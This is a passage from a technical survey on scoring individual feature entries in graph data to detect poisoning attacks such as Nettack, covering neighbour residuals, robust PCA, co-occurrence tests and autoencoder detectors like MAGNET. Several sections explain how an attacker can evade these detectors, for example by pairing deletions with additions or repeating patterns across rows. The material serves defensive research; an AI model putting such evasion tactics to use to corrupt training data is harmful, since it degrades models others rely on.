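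Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the planted pattern is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. An attacker who plants a weaker pattern would have done better to use the stronger natural one. A comparable rule for graphs would be to check the most influential entries first. That should limit the damage an attacker can do unnoticed, although unaltered papers also contain influential words.

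### What the defender may know

If the defender knows which entries are false, he only has to fill in missing values. *Robust Time-Varying Graph Signal Recovery for Dynamic Physical Sensor Network Data* (Yamagata and Ono, 2022) models missing values at known positions separately from outliers at unknown positions. If the defender knows only the proportion of false entries, he can flag that proportion, starting with the highest scores, but he still needs scores that rank the entries well. If he knows neither, he also has to choose the threshold.

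Wu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *GraphMU*, compared these three levels of knowledge for whole nodes. They started with a GCN already trained on attacked data. For altered features, they propose flagging a node if enough of its neighbours have few words in common with it, replacing its row with the average of its neighbours' rows, and briefly retraining the model on the surrounding part of the graph. (For the experiments themselves, the paper names a different detector, a trained model called BWGNN.)

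The repair worked worst when the defender knew only the proportion of attacked nodes, worse even than when the defender knew nothing. On Cora under Nettack, knowing nothing was about as good as knowing every attacked node, and on Pubmed it was only slightly worse. This is probably because a defender who knows the proportion flags only that many nodes, so each unaltered node high in the ranking displaces an attacked one. Without the cap, Wu and colleagues flagged more nodes, including some unaltered ones. Flagging more nodes also gave the model more correctly labelled data for retraining, so the good result without the cap is weak evidence that the detector found the right nodes.

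Clean reference data help more than knowing what proportion of entries were attacked. With an old copy of the same rows, the defender can subtract one matrix from the other and then only has to separate attacks from honest edits. Clean rows from other papers show which words normally occur together, without the attacker's influence. For the isolated paper, though, they show only how unusual the nineteenth word is, not whether an attacker added it. After a poisoning attack, a defender may have neither kind of reference data and can only hope that honest entries dominate the altered matrix.

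A detector may need to assume less if it has a small trusted sample. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) considers datasets in which most points may be false, so that several answers fit equally well. The learner can return a list of possible answers, or use a few verified points to choose between them. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the number of verified points can be much smaller than the number of features. Neither work is about graphs, but a defender of Cora could do something similar by checking 20 papers against the published originals. The sample would be unlikely to include an altered paper, but the defender could use it to choose between rival models of clean data.

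### When false features spread to links and labels

Bob's fake profile, mentioned earlier, is an example of what In and colleagues call dependency-aware noise on graphs (DANG), which leaves the defender with no clean source of data. To simulate it, they picked 10%, 30% or 50% of the nodes and flipped each entry in a picked node's feature row with probability equal to that row's share of ones. They then linked each of these nodes to the nodes it now resembled most, added some random links, and redrew the training and validation labels according to the classes of neighbouring nodes.

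For an 18-word Cora paper, this means about 18 flips, nearly all of them additions, so the row ends up with about 36 words. Even when half the rows are noisy, only about 0.6% of all entries are false, so the corruption is still sparse. The comparison with neighbours becomes less reliable, though, because the new links tend to lead to papers that contain the same false words.

When noise affected half the nodes, AirGNN's accuracy on Cora fell from 85.0% to 56.2%. DA-GNN, which In and colleagues built for this kind of noise, fell from 86.2% to 69.7%. Most of its advantage came from modelling how features affect links. DA-GNN still reached 68.7% without modelling how features and links affect labels, but only 56.1% when it modelled neither effect.

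The lead disappeared in a more realistic test on two graphs of Amazon products, where 100 simulated fraudsters each posted ten fake reviews copied from real ones. On car products, SG-GSR scored 62.0% and DA-GNN 61.4%, and on garden products both scored 80.2%. These experiments also provide little evidence about detecting attacks on single entries, because the flips are random instead of chosen to do harm, and DA-GNN estimates which links are clean without scoring each feature entry. The study by In and colleagues also leaves out the reverse effect, in which fake followers change what a user sees and clicks on, and therefore the user's features.

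### When one edit changes a whole row

In a text-attributed graph, each node comes with a text, such as an abstract or a profile. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) writes the features as $x_i = f(s_i)$, where a language model $f$ turns the text $s_i$ into a vector of $d$ numbers. One edit to the text can change all $d$ entries in the node's row, as with the Reddit posts mentioned earlier. $E_2$ may then have few nonzero rows, but those rows have no zeros, so a correct keep-mask would reject them entirely.

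In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) set the attack budget as a number of edited texts. They replaced the texts of 40% of the test nodes in evasion attacks and 80% of the training nodes in poisoning attacks. With their data split, each is 8% of all nodes. If the edits change every coordinate in those nodes' rows of the feature matrix, 8% of its entries are false, compared with six in nearly 3.9 million for a typical Nettack attack on Cora.

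An attack that changes many entries does not necessarily do great damage. Ma and colleagues found that graph networks with language-model features lost less accuracy under text poisoning than a baseline with simpler text features. But the altered vectors may be harder to recognise, since each is the normal encoding of a readable text. A defender who trusts the links can still compare a text with those of its neighbours. Lei and colleagues found that relying on one source of information can backfire when the attacker targets it. GNNGuard, which filters links by feature similarity, was among the best defences against changed links in test data but was notably vulnerable to changed texts, against which a plain GCN held up well. The language model spreads an edit across the row, so a defender would have to search the text itself to find it.

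## How can an entry be scored without training a model?

A defender willing to make some of these assumptions can score every entry with simple sums or standard matrix calculations. Each entry can be compared with the node's neighbours, with a few patterns that run through the whole matrix, or with the other words in the same row. No published work appears to report how many altered entries any of these scores detects on a graph like Cora, so the arguments for and against them rest on arithmetic and on experiments from related fields.

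Statisticians have long worked on this problem in data without a graph. They call a wrong value in an otherwise sound row a cellwise outlier. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) report in *Cellwise Outliers* that methods for single cells are becoming dominant for data with many columns. One reason is that a few wrong cells can affect many rows. If each of a row's $d$ entries is independently wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected share of rows with at least one wrong entry is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^d$. Cora has 1,433 words per row, so an error rate of one entry in 2,000 would affect about 51% of the rows, and a defender who discarded every affected row would lose about half the papers.

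### The neighbour residual

For a node $i$ with neighbours $\mathcal N(i)$, the neighbour residual is the distance between an entry and the neighbours' average:

$$s_{ij}=\Big|x_{ij}-\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(i)}x_{uj}\Big|.$$

Suppose a Cora paper has four neighbours and the defender checks four words.

| Word | In the paper? | Neighbours with the word | Neighbour average | Score |
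|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | no | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Words B and C get the highest possible score, but this doesn't show whether an attacker changed their entries. An attacker may have added B, or the author may have an interest that none of the four neighbours shares. C may be missing because an attacker deleted it or because the author used a synonym. A low score doesn't show that an entry is unaltered either. If an attacker added A, the altered entry scores 0.25, while the original would have scored 0.75.

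Genuine words like B are common. If words were unrelated to links, a word of average frequency would be absent from all four neighbours 95% of the time. The real figure is lower because linked papers share vocabulary and some words appear in many papers. But even if only a third of Cora's 49,216 nonzero entries scored 1, about 16,400 genuine entries would tie with the six or so from a Nettack attack, and the defender could not rank them.

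The score can also be high for the wrong node. A word added to a paper enters the averages of all that paper's neighbours, and if one of them has no other link, its genuine 0 for that word also scores 1.

The calculation requires very little computation. The defender adds each word of each paper to the totals of that paper's neighbours, which takes roughly 190,000 additions for Cora.

The same score follows from the graph Laplacian, $L=D-A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of link counts, here without self-links. Multiplying $L$ by a column of $X$ gives, for each node, its number of links times its difference from the neighbours' average. The whole matrix of scores is therefore $|D^{-1}LX|$, with the absolute value taken cell by cell. The Laplacian also measures how far a whole column $x$ disagrees with the links:

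$$x^\top L\,x=\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal E}(x_u-x_v)^2.$$

For a binary feature, this is the number of links where only one end has the feature. *Detecting Localized Categorical Attributes on Graphs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2016) uses this count to find attributes that pick out a distinct region of a graph. In its social network example, having attended a particular university is such an attribute, but being male is not. A neighbour residual could therefore help to check a user's university, but would be almost useless for checking their sex.

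The count also gives binary features a natural threshold. An entry with score $s$ at a node with $m$ links disagrees with $ms$ neighbours, and flipping it would leave $m(1-s)$ disagreements. Flipping therefore makes the column smoother exactly when the score is above 0.5. For word B, flipping the entry would reduce the disagreements from four to none.

*Community-based anomaly detection using spectral graph filtering* (Francisquini, Lorena and Nascimento, 2022) describes SpecF, a method that uses more than a node's immediate neighbours. It splits a signal, one number per node, into eigenvectors of a Laplacian. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change slowly along the links, and those with large eigenvalues change abruptly. SpecF keeps only the slow part, with a cut-off set by the number of communities in the graph, and flags the nodes whose values this filtering changes most. A defender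 could score entries by running it on each column of $X$. Computing all the eigenvectors takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, about 20 billion for Cora. But the filter flattens a lone word whether it is genuine or false, so word B would probably still look suspicious.

### Scaling the residual

With continuous features, residuals in different columns have different units. A gap of 200 may be normal for a payment total in dollars and impossible for an age in years. The defender needs to know how much each feature usually differs between neighbours.

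Shekhar, Lu and Zhang (2001), in *Detecting Graph-based Spatial Outliers*, worked this out for one feature at a time, on a network of about 900 traffic stations on the freeways around Minneapolis and St Paul. They took each station's signed residual $r_i$, its value minus the average of its neighbours, and flagged the station if

$$\left|\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right|>\theta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the residuals. If the values follow a normal distribution, a threshold $\theta$ of about 2 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a feature matrix, each column gets its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Even when the assumption holds, a 95% rule flags one clean entry in twenty, or 194,000 in a matrix the size of Cora's.

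Words don't follow a normal distribution, and the rule works badly for them. For a word of average frequency in Cora that is unrelated to the links, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.125 when each paper has four neighbours. A paper that contains the word scores 8 if no neighbour has it and 4 if two do, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every occurrence. Scaling makes rare words look the most suspicious, since a word found in a fifth of all papers would score only 2.2 when no neighbour has it.

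Altered values can also inflate $\sigma$, which makes them harder to detect. The usual remedy is a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect, such as the median absolute deviation. This doesn't work for rare words, because most of their residuals are exactly zero. The median absolute deviation is then also zero, and the defender can't divide by it.

### When neighbours differ

The neighbour residual is misleading where linked nodes tend to differ. In a trading network where sellers deal only with buyers, a seller's genuine entry for "is a seller" scores 1. If a fraudster changes the entry to 0, the score also falls to 0, so the false entry looks normal.

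Label homophily doesn't determine which features behave this way. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the average share of same-class neighbours is only 0.25 in Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles, but linked articles could still share many of the nouns used as features. *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution* (2024) compares label homophily with a measure of how similar neighbours' features are after controlling for class. The correlations were only about 0.4 (Pearson) and about 0.2 (Kendall, which compares rankings).

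The defender therefore has to check each feature separately. Zheng and colleagues list a measure for this, attribute homophily. It averages over the whole graph, so a few altered entries should hardly affect it.

### The low-rank residual

A false value can look normal in its own column but be unlikely given the rest of its row. A height of 1.90 metres is ordinary and so is a weight of 45 kilograms, but very few adults have both. *Detecting deviating data cells* (2016) makes the same point with a two-column example and proposes what it describes as the first method to find such cells from the correlations between columns.

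Truncated singular value decomposition, or truncated SVD, is a simpler way to use these correlations. It approximates $X$ with $r$ patterns of words:

$$\hat X=U_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top,\qquad s_{ij}=|x_{ij}-\hat x_{ij}|.$$

Each column of $V_r$ is a pattern, a list of weights over all words, and $U_r\Sigma_r$ holds the strength of each pattern in each paper. No other matrix of rank $r$ has a smaller sum of squared residuals than their product, $U_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top$. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, replaces this linear approximation with a learned one. For Cora and 50 patterns, computing all 3.9 million predictions from the product takes about 194 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do quickly.

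With $P=V_rV_r^\top$, the prediction for word $j$ in paper $i$ is

$$\hat x_{ij}=\sum_k x_{ik}P_{kj}.$$

All the words in the row contribute to the prediction for word $j$, including $j$ itself, which has weight $P_{jj}$. This weight averages $r/d$, or 3.5% with 50 patterns on Cora. If the other words in the paper don't predict an average word, its residual is about 0.97, whether or not an attacker added it. But a word may be so frequent that one pattern consists almost entirely of that word. $P_{jj}$ is then close to 1, so a change to the entry changes the prediction by nearly the same amount and leaves almost no residual.

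The words Nettack tends to add are another difficulty. "Probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference" often occur together, so they probably belong to the same pattern. If an attacker adds several of them to a paper on neural networks, each false word helps to predict the others.

The number of patterns, $r$, is hard to choose. *GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined the same choice for the links. Earlier defences kept only about the 50 largest singular values of the adjacency matrix, because attacks such as Nettack mostly affect the smallest ones. Keeping more singular values raised accuracy considerably on clean Cora data, so the discarded part included a lot of real structure. If the same is true of $X$, a small $r$ leaves large residuals on clean entries, while a large $r$ lets the altered entries into the prediction.

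The most direct evidence on features is discouraging. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) examines seven defences, chosen mainly for their popularity, and only one, SVD-GCN, deliberately deals with altered features. It replaces the binary feature matrix with a low-rank approximation. In preliminary experiments, it was not much more robust than an undefended GCN, even when the attacker ignored the defence. Either the harmful part of the altered words survived the approximation, or the approximation did about as much damage as it prevented. The paper didn't score individual entries, so the residual (the difference between an entry and its approximation) could still be a useful score.

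### Robust principal component analysis

Large errors are a further problem for methods that minimise squared residuals. According to *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010), a single grossly corrupted entry is enough to break classical principal component analysis. A binary entry can be wrong by at most 1, so the problem matters more for continuous features, such as the Reddit vectors in the GAIM experiments.

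Robust principal component analysis splits $X$ into a low-rank background $B$ and a sparse remainder $C$:

$$\min_{B,C}\;\lVert B\rVert_*+\lambda\lVert C\rVert_1\quad\text{with}\quad B+C=X.$$

The first term is the sum of the singular values of $B$ and favours a background made of few patterns. The second is the sum of the absolute values in $C$ and favours few corrections. The suspicion score is $|c_{ij}|$. The defender doesn't need to know the rank of the background or the number of altered entries. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* gives a standard setting for the remaining parameter, $\lambda=1/\sqrt{\max(n,d)}$.

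With this setting, the researchers prove that the split is exactly right with high probability if

$$\mathrm{rank}(B)\le\frac{\rho_r\min(n,d)}{\mu\,\log^2\max(n,d)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert C\rVert_0\le\rho_s\,nd,$$

where $\lVert C\rVert_0$ is the number of corrupted entries and $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ are constants whose values the theorem doesn't give. As mentioned earlier, the corrupted positions must also be random. The errors can have any size or sign. The number $\mu$ measures how unevenly the patterns spread over rows and columns. For the columns, the condition is that no $P_{jj}$ exceeds $\mu r/d$, so a word with a pattern almost to itself makes $\mu$ large and the permitted rank small.

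A typical attack on Cora easily meets the limit on the number of corrupted entries. It doesn't meet the condition on their positions, but the method may still work. In surveillance video, it separated pedestrians from the background even though pedestrians cover connected patches of the picture.

The condition on rank is a bigger obstacle. It limits a matrix of Cora's size to about $23\rho_r/\mu$ patterns, and real word data have a higher rank than that even if every paper follows one of a few topics. A topic may give a word a 5% chance of appearing, but the entry is always 0 or 1. The differences between these chances and the actual entries aren't small, and they aren't limited to a few entries in which a word is present. The exact equation $B+C=X$ has no separate term for them.

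At the standard setting, $\lambda=1/\sqrt{2708}$, most genuine words would probably go into $C$ along with the altered ones. Suppose the only 1s in the matrix come from a topic whose $b$ words all occur in the same $a$ papers. This block adds $\sqrt{ab}$ to the objective if it goes into $B$ and $\lambda ab$ if it goes into $C$, so it belongs in $B$ only if $ab$ is greater than 2,708. For a topic of 18 words, at least 151 papers would have to contain all 18, and the words of real topics occur together much less consistently. Raising $\lambda$ moves more genuine words into $B$, but without clean data the defender can't tell when to stop.

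In other uses of text, the goal is to put distinctive words in $C$. The researchers suggest that the background could capture words common to all documents, and the sparse part could capture the few keywords that distinguish each one. *Decomposing background topics from keywords by Principal Component Pursuit* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) models documents this way and reports better retrieval than with classical methods. A defender who used the same split as a detector would get a list of each paper's most distinctive words.

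Pooled data may suit the method better. *Race, Religion and the City* (2016) counted how often each of 10,132 words appeared in Twitter messages from 2,800 US counties. Robust principal component analysis put most of the outliers in the sparse part and the real differences in language use in the low-rank part. Each entry combines many messages, so it varies more smoothly than the presence of a word in one abstract. Features such as monthly payment totals might be similar, but the study did not test the method on deliberately planted false values.

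The method works very well on simulated data that meet the conditions. The researchers tested it on square matrices with up to 3,000 rows, corrupting 5% or 10% of the entries at random, and it recovered the correct rank and number of corrupted entries every time. The largest matrix took a little over three minutes on a workstation of the time, and a video of 200 frames took about 43 minutes. In another simulation, they gave a similar algorithm the positions of the corrupted entries, which someone defending against an attack would not know, and it recovered the background over a much wider range of ranks and error rates.

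### Nettack's co-occurrence test

Zügner and colleagues devised a test of whether a word fits its row, but they designed it for the attacker to use. The test uses a second graph whose nodes are words, with two words linked if at least one paper in the clean data contains both.

Let $T_i$ be the set of words originally in paper $i$, and let $c_k$ be the number of words linked to word $k$. $E_{kj}$ is 1 if words $k$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if not. Pick a word of the paper at random, then move to one of its linked words at random. The probability of arriving at word $j$ is

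$$p(j\mid T_i)=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{k\in T_i}\frac{E_{kj}}{c_k}.$$

The attacker may add $j$ only if this probability is more than half of the highest possible value, which is the value for a word linked to every word in the paper. Dividing by $c_k$ makes a link to a specialised word count for more than a link to a word that occurs with almost everything.

To turn the test into a detector, a defender can apply it to each word that is present, using the other words in the observed row:

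$$s_{ij}=1-\frac{\sum_{k\in T'_i\setminus\{j\}}E_{kj}/c_k}{\sum_{k\in T'_i\setminus\{j\}}1/c_k}.$$

Here $T'_i$ is the set of words now in the paper, including any that an attacker has added. A word linked to all the others scores 0, a word linked to none scores 1, and Nettack's limit corresponds to 0.5. The defender has to leave paper $i$ out when building the word graph, because otherwise the paper would link all its words to each other and every entry would score 0.

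In a hypothetical example, a paper contains the words "learning", "neuron" and "synapse", which are linked to 1,000, 100 and 50 words respectively. Their weights $1/c_k$ are 0.001, 0.010 and 0.020, which add up to 0.031. The defender tests a fourth word.

| Word tested | Linked to | Sum of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cortex | neuron, synapse | 0.030 | 0.03 |
| bayesian | learning, neuron | 0.011 | 0.65 |
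| david | learning | 0.001 | 0.97 |

Nettack could add "cortex" here but not the other two. A word linked only to "synapse" would also pass, with a score of 0.35, so a single specialised word can decide the result. The detector would flag "bayesian" even if the author were the first to apply Bayesian methods to neurons.

This again takes little computation. An 18-word paper contains 153 pairs of words, so scoring the words present in Cora's papers takes about 414,000 pair counts, followed by about 840,000 look-ups. If the defender stores the number of papers that contain each pair, they can leave one paper out by subtracting one from the count for each of its pairs.

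A weakness is that two words are linked if they appear together in even one paper. An attacker who adds the same false word to two similar papers therefore links it to the words those papers share. Leaving out one of the papers doesn't remove these links, because the other paper still creates them.

### Deletions, and attacks that pass the test

The test doesn't restrict deletions. Zügner and colleagues call them "uncritical" because removing a word creates no new co-occurrence. A defender could reverse the test and flag a missing word if it is linked to most of the words in the paper, but this would produce many false alarms because an average Cora paper lacks about 1,415 words and frequent words are linked to nearly every other word.

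Deletions can also hide additions, because a defender sees only the words left after the attack. If the attacker in the small case removes "synapse" and adds "bayesian", the remaining original words are "learning" and "neuron". "Bayesian" is linked to both, so its score falls from 0.65 to 0. Nettack doesn't use this trick, because it always compares new words with the original ones.

Even without such tricks, an attack built to pass the test will also pass a detector that uses it. The links between an added word and the paper's original words come from other papers, so they remain when the defender leaves this paper out. The detector flags only words that score above 0.5, and the attacker chose only words that score below that. The defender's scores can differ slightly from the attacker's, because the link counts change a little and the observed row contains other added words. But words chosen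 to suggest the same wrong class probably occur together, so they would lower one another's scores.

An attacker can pass the test with little effort. Zügner and colleagues compute the permitted words for every node once, before the attack starts, and the attack still succeeds under these restrictions. A stricter threshold would flag some of the added words but also more genuine ones, and an attacker who knew the new threshold could shorten the list of permitted words.

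A score that the attacker didn't plan for is more likely to detect the changes. Some of the words that Nettack changed most often under the test were rare in the class of the attacked papers. In Cora-ML, "acquisition" occurred only once among the theory papers, and "reported" only once among those on probabilistic models. Nettack also doesn't compare added words with the neighbours' words, so the neighbour residual may still give some information, despite the ties. An adaptive attacker could get around this by also computing the residual and excluding words whose residual exceeds the threshold.

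## How do trained models score an entry?

A trained model learns to predict each entry and can combine evidence from the links, the patterns in the whole matrix and the other words in the row. The defender uses the residuals as suspicion scores. The model has no labelled examples of tampering, so it has to learn what normal values look like from the same matrix that the attacker may have altered.

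### MAGNET's detector

MAGNET, the 2023 method of Zhou and colleagues, begins with a graph autoencoder, which compresses its input into a shorter description and then tries to rebuild the input from it. A GCN does the compression, so the description of a paper also draws on the papers it links to:

$$Z=\mathrm{GCN}(X,A),\qquad X'=\mathrm{FFN}(Z).$$

$Z$ has one row of $h$ numbers per node, and FFN is an ordinary feed-forward network that turns each row back into $d$ feature values. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to bring $X'$ as close to $X$ as possible. The compression should preserve words that fit the paper and its neighbours but lose odd ones, leaving them with large residuals.

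The detector then compares the two matrices:

$$M=1-\mathrm{threshold}\big(\lVert X-X'\rVert_1,\tau\big).$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ normally stands for a single number, but $M$ has a value for every entry, so here it must mean the table of absolute differences. The experiments use a binary mask, which marks an entry 1 (keep) if its absolute residual is at most $\tau$ and 0 otherwise.

A sentence beside the equation gives $M_{ij}=1$ the opposite meaning, that the entry should get a new value. This looks like a mistake, because the next sentence describes a mask made mostly of ones, and MAGNET's repair step keeps the result close to the observed data only where $M$ is 1. The pictures in the appendix also use 1 for altered entries. Anyone who reimplements the method should first check which meaning applies, because using the wrong one would repair the clean entries and keep the altered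 ones.

Zhou and colleagues also considered searching for the mask and the clean signal together, much as robust principal component analysis does, but decided against it because the joint problem would be far harder to solve. The separate autoencoder trains quickly. On Cora, the whole program took 45.7 seconds with the autoencoder and 33.6 seconds when given the true mask, so 1,000 rounds of autoencoder training took about 12 seconds. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, the difference was about five and a half minutes for 10,000 rounds.

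### Training loss and threshold

The error that the model minimises in training can differ from the error used to score entries. Zhou and colleagues score entries by absolute difference but train on squared differences, which penalise one large error more heavily than several small ones. They want a reconstruction without extreme errors, and they consider squared error the more general choice when the noise distribution is unknown. Avoiding extreme errors seems to conflict with detection, because an altered entry stands out only if the model's reconstruction is far from the altered value, and a loss that discourages large errors also pushes the model to reproduce false values. With binary features no error can exceed 1, so this conflict probably matters more for continuous data.

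They tried both losses on seven graphs and compared the classifier's accuracy after the repair. Neither loss was best on every graph. Squared error seemed the safer choice, especially where feature values had a small range, while absolute error tended to do better on heterophilous graphs such as Wisconsin, a network of university web pages. When trained on absolute error, the detector found much the same altered entries whatever the threshold $\tau$. Training on squared error made the result depend heavily on $\tau$, but gave a more reliable mask when $\tau$ was well chosen.

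For binary features, there is a simple possible explanation. If a model could predict only one constant per word, the best constant under squared error would be the share of papers that contain the word. Under absolute error it would be the median, which is 0 for any word that occurs in fewer than half the papers. Each such word would then have a residual of 1 in papers that contain it and 0 in papers that don't, so any threshold between 0 and 1 would produce the same mask. A real autoencoder makes a separate prediction for each paper, but absolute error will still pull most predictions for rare words towards 0.

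It is hard to tell from the published results which values of $\tau$ are well chosen. Zhou and colleagues show for three citation networks that raising $\tau$ flags fewer entries. They judged the masks by counting the altered entries that each mask flags (true positives) and misses (false negatives). These counts always add up to the number of altered entries, so together they measure only recall, which never drops as $\tau$ is lowered. A threshold low enough to flag the entire matrix would have perfect recall. To choose $\tau$ sensibly, a defender also needs to know how many clean entries each value flags.

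In the main experiments, the threshold $\tau$ was 0.1 for every graph, although feature values run from 0 to about 1.25 on Pubmed and from −3 to 3 on Wiki-CS, a network of Wikipedia articles. For Pubmed, Zhou and colleagues counted an entry as altered if it had changed by more than 0.005. With $\tau$ at 0.1, even a model that predicted the clean value exactly would miss every change between 0.005 and 0.1.

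### Why present words look suspicious

In sparse binary data, the absolute residual mostly reflects whether a word is present, as with the neighbour and low-rank residuals. Suppose the autoencoder has learned nothing about individual papers and predicts Cora's base rate, 0.0127, for a word of average frequency. The word then scores 0.987 wherever it is present and 0.013 wherever it is absent, whether or not an attacker changed the entry.

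A better model narrows this gap, but a large one remains. At threshold $\tau$, the mask flags a present word if its predicted value is below $1-\tau$, and an absent word if its predicted value is above $\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$, a genuine word avoids being flagged only if the model predicts at least 0.9 for it. Knowing a paper's topic might raise the chance of a word from 1% to 20% or 30%, but rarely to 90%, so the mask will flag most genuine words unless the autoencoder has nearly memorised the row. The mask also flags a deleted word if its predicted value is above 0.1. But if the prediction is 0.2, and that prediction is accurate for similar papers, four out of five of them genuinely lack the word, and the mask flags its absence in all of those too.

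Zhou and colleagues' main detection result is that the mask found 60% of the altered entries on Cora at $\tau=0.1$, which they call a reliable foundation for the repair. They give no precision or false positive rate, and the accompanying picture shows flagged entries only at positions the attack had changed.

The attack in this test replaced whole rows with the rows of other papers, which adds some words and deletes others. For each target, it drew 100 random papers and copied the row that differed most from the original, which favours long rows that share no words with it. If a 27-word row replaces an 18-word row and they share no words, 45 entries change, and 27 of them (60%) are additions. A defender could find all of these additions without training a model, by flagging every 1 in the matrix.

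This calculation uses hypothetical row lengths and doesn't prove that the autoencoder did no better than flagging every 1. But a recall of 60% is possible whether or not it did better, and only the missing false positive rate could show which is true.

Zhou and colleagues also tested MAGNET against feature changes made by Metattack. They drew no masks for that attack because it put most of its changes into so few nodes that a picture would have shown only a few horizontal lines. Their recall results therefore cover only replaced rows, not changes that an algorithm chose for the harm they do.

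### Likelihoods and standardised residuals

A trained model can score an entry using the probability $q_{ij}$ that it gives to the value the defender observes. If the model predicts that paper $i$ contains word $j$ with probability $\hat p_{ij}$, then $q_{ij}$ is $\hat p_{ij}$ when the word is present and $1-\hat p_{ij}$ when it is absent. The absolute residual is $1-q_{ij}$. The standardised residual divides this by the standard deviation of a 0/1 variable, $\sqrt{\hat p_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})}$, which gives $\sqrt{(1-q_{ij})/q_{ij}}$. The likelihood score is $-\ln q_{ij}$.

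| Entry | Predicted probability of the word | Absolute residual | Likelihood score | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 0.001 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 31.6 |
| present | 0.0127 | 0.987 | 4.37 | 8.82 |
| present | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 2 |
| absent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| absent | 0.0127 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

All three scores fall as $q_{ij}$ rises, so they rank the entries in the same order, and a suitable threshold on any of them flags the same entries. The absolute residual hardly distinguishes a one-in-a-thousand word from an average one (0.999 against 0.987), while the likelihood score separates them clearly (6.91 against 4.37). This wider spacing doesn't help to flag single entries, but it helps a defender who adds up the scores of a row, because a very improbable word then noticeably raises the total. For continuous features, the model can also learn how much each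 feature usually varies, and dividing the residual by that amount changes the order.

To get a different order on binary data, the defender has to assume something about the attack. Suppose an attacker turns each 0 into a 1 with a small probability $a$, and each 1 into a 0 with a small probability $b$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an observed value is false are approximately

$$a\,\frac{1-\hat p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}}\ \text{ for a present word},\qquad b\,\frac{\hat p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}}\ \text{ for an absent word.}$$

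If $a=b$, this again gives the same order as the absolute residual. An attacker who flipped Cora's entries at random would delete a word only about once in 79 flips, so the absolute residual suits attackers who almost never delete. A defender who expects as many deletions as additions should set $b$ to about 78 times $a$, which moves all absent words up the ranking relative to present ones. An absent word with a predicted probability of 0.5 is then as suspicious as an average present word. With the absolute residual, it would need a predicted probability of 0.987 to be as suspicious. Setting a lower threshold for absent words than for present ones has a similar effect.

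None of this makes up for the rarity of attacks. With six random flips in the matrix, $a$ and $b$ are about 1.5 in a million, and a present word of average frequency has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of being false. A present word is more likely to be false than genuine only if the model gives it a probability below 1.5 in a million. Even a word that occurs in only one Cora paper has a frequency of 1 in 2,708, so it is hard to see how these data could justify a probability that low. A false word and a genuine word with the same predicted probability also tie under every one of these scores.

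### When the model learns the false entries

These calculations don't account for how the model learned to make its predictions, and a model trained on altered data may also learn the alterations. Zhou and colleagues' published code adds noise to the feature matrix before running the autoencoder to find the noisy entries. The model therefore predicts each entry from input that includes that entry, and is trained to match it.

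The simplest way to reduce the training error is to copy the input to the output. A model that copied perfectly would reproduce every false value and leave no residuals. The compression and the GCN's averaging, which mixes each row with those of its neighbours, both prevent perfect copying. But neither guarantees that the values the model fails to copy are the ones the attacker changed.

How much the false entries affect training depends on how many there are and how alike they are. A model that predicts 0.0127 everywhere on Cora has a total squared error of about 48,600. Six scattered false words account for about six of that, so learning them would barely reduce the error. If an attacker adds the same four words to 100 papers, those entries account for about 400. The model can remove much of this error by learning that the four words go together, as it would for a real topic, and the residuals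 of the false words then shrink. The detector is therefore most likely to learn to accept false entries when an attack repeats a pattern across many rows.

A small attack can benefit from word patterns that already exist in the data. Related false words such as "bayesian" and "inference" can lower one another's scores, as they can with the low-rank residual. Here, they do so by moving the paper's compressed description towards their topic.

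More training rounds give the model more opportunity to memorise individual rows. Zhou and colleagues mention using fewer rounds to save time. Stopping early might also keep the residuals of false entries from shrinking, but it would leave larger residuals on genuine rare words too.

### Predicting hidden entries

A defender can stop an entry from supporting its own prediction by hiding it from the model. Masked language models are trained this way, by filling in blanked-out words of a sentence from the remaining words. Li and Wu (2022) apply the idea to graphs in MaskGAE, which hides edges. Shen, Shen and Pan (2025) apply it to node features in ACGMAE, a defence in which the model reconstructs masked features. This is meant to reduce the influence of a feature attack on what the model learns. They aim to produce a robust representation of the graph, but a defender could also use hidden features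 to score entries.

One way to do this is to split the entries at random into ten groups. For each group $g$, the defender trains a model on the other nine groups and uses it to predict the entries in $g$. The score is

$$s_{ij}=\big|x_{ij}-f_g(X_{-g},A)_{ij}\big|,$$

where $X_{-g}$ is the feature matrix with group $g$ hidden and $f_g$ is the model for that group. The hidden entries have to stay out of the training error as well as the input, since the weights could otherwise still memorise them. With binary features, the input also needs a separate marker for "hidden", because a 0 would tell the model that the word is absent. Ten autoencoders as cheap as MAGNET's would take about two minutes to train on Cora.

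This removes the low-rank residual's blind spot for very frequent words, because a hidden entry can't affect its own prediction.

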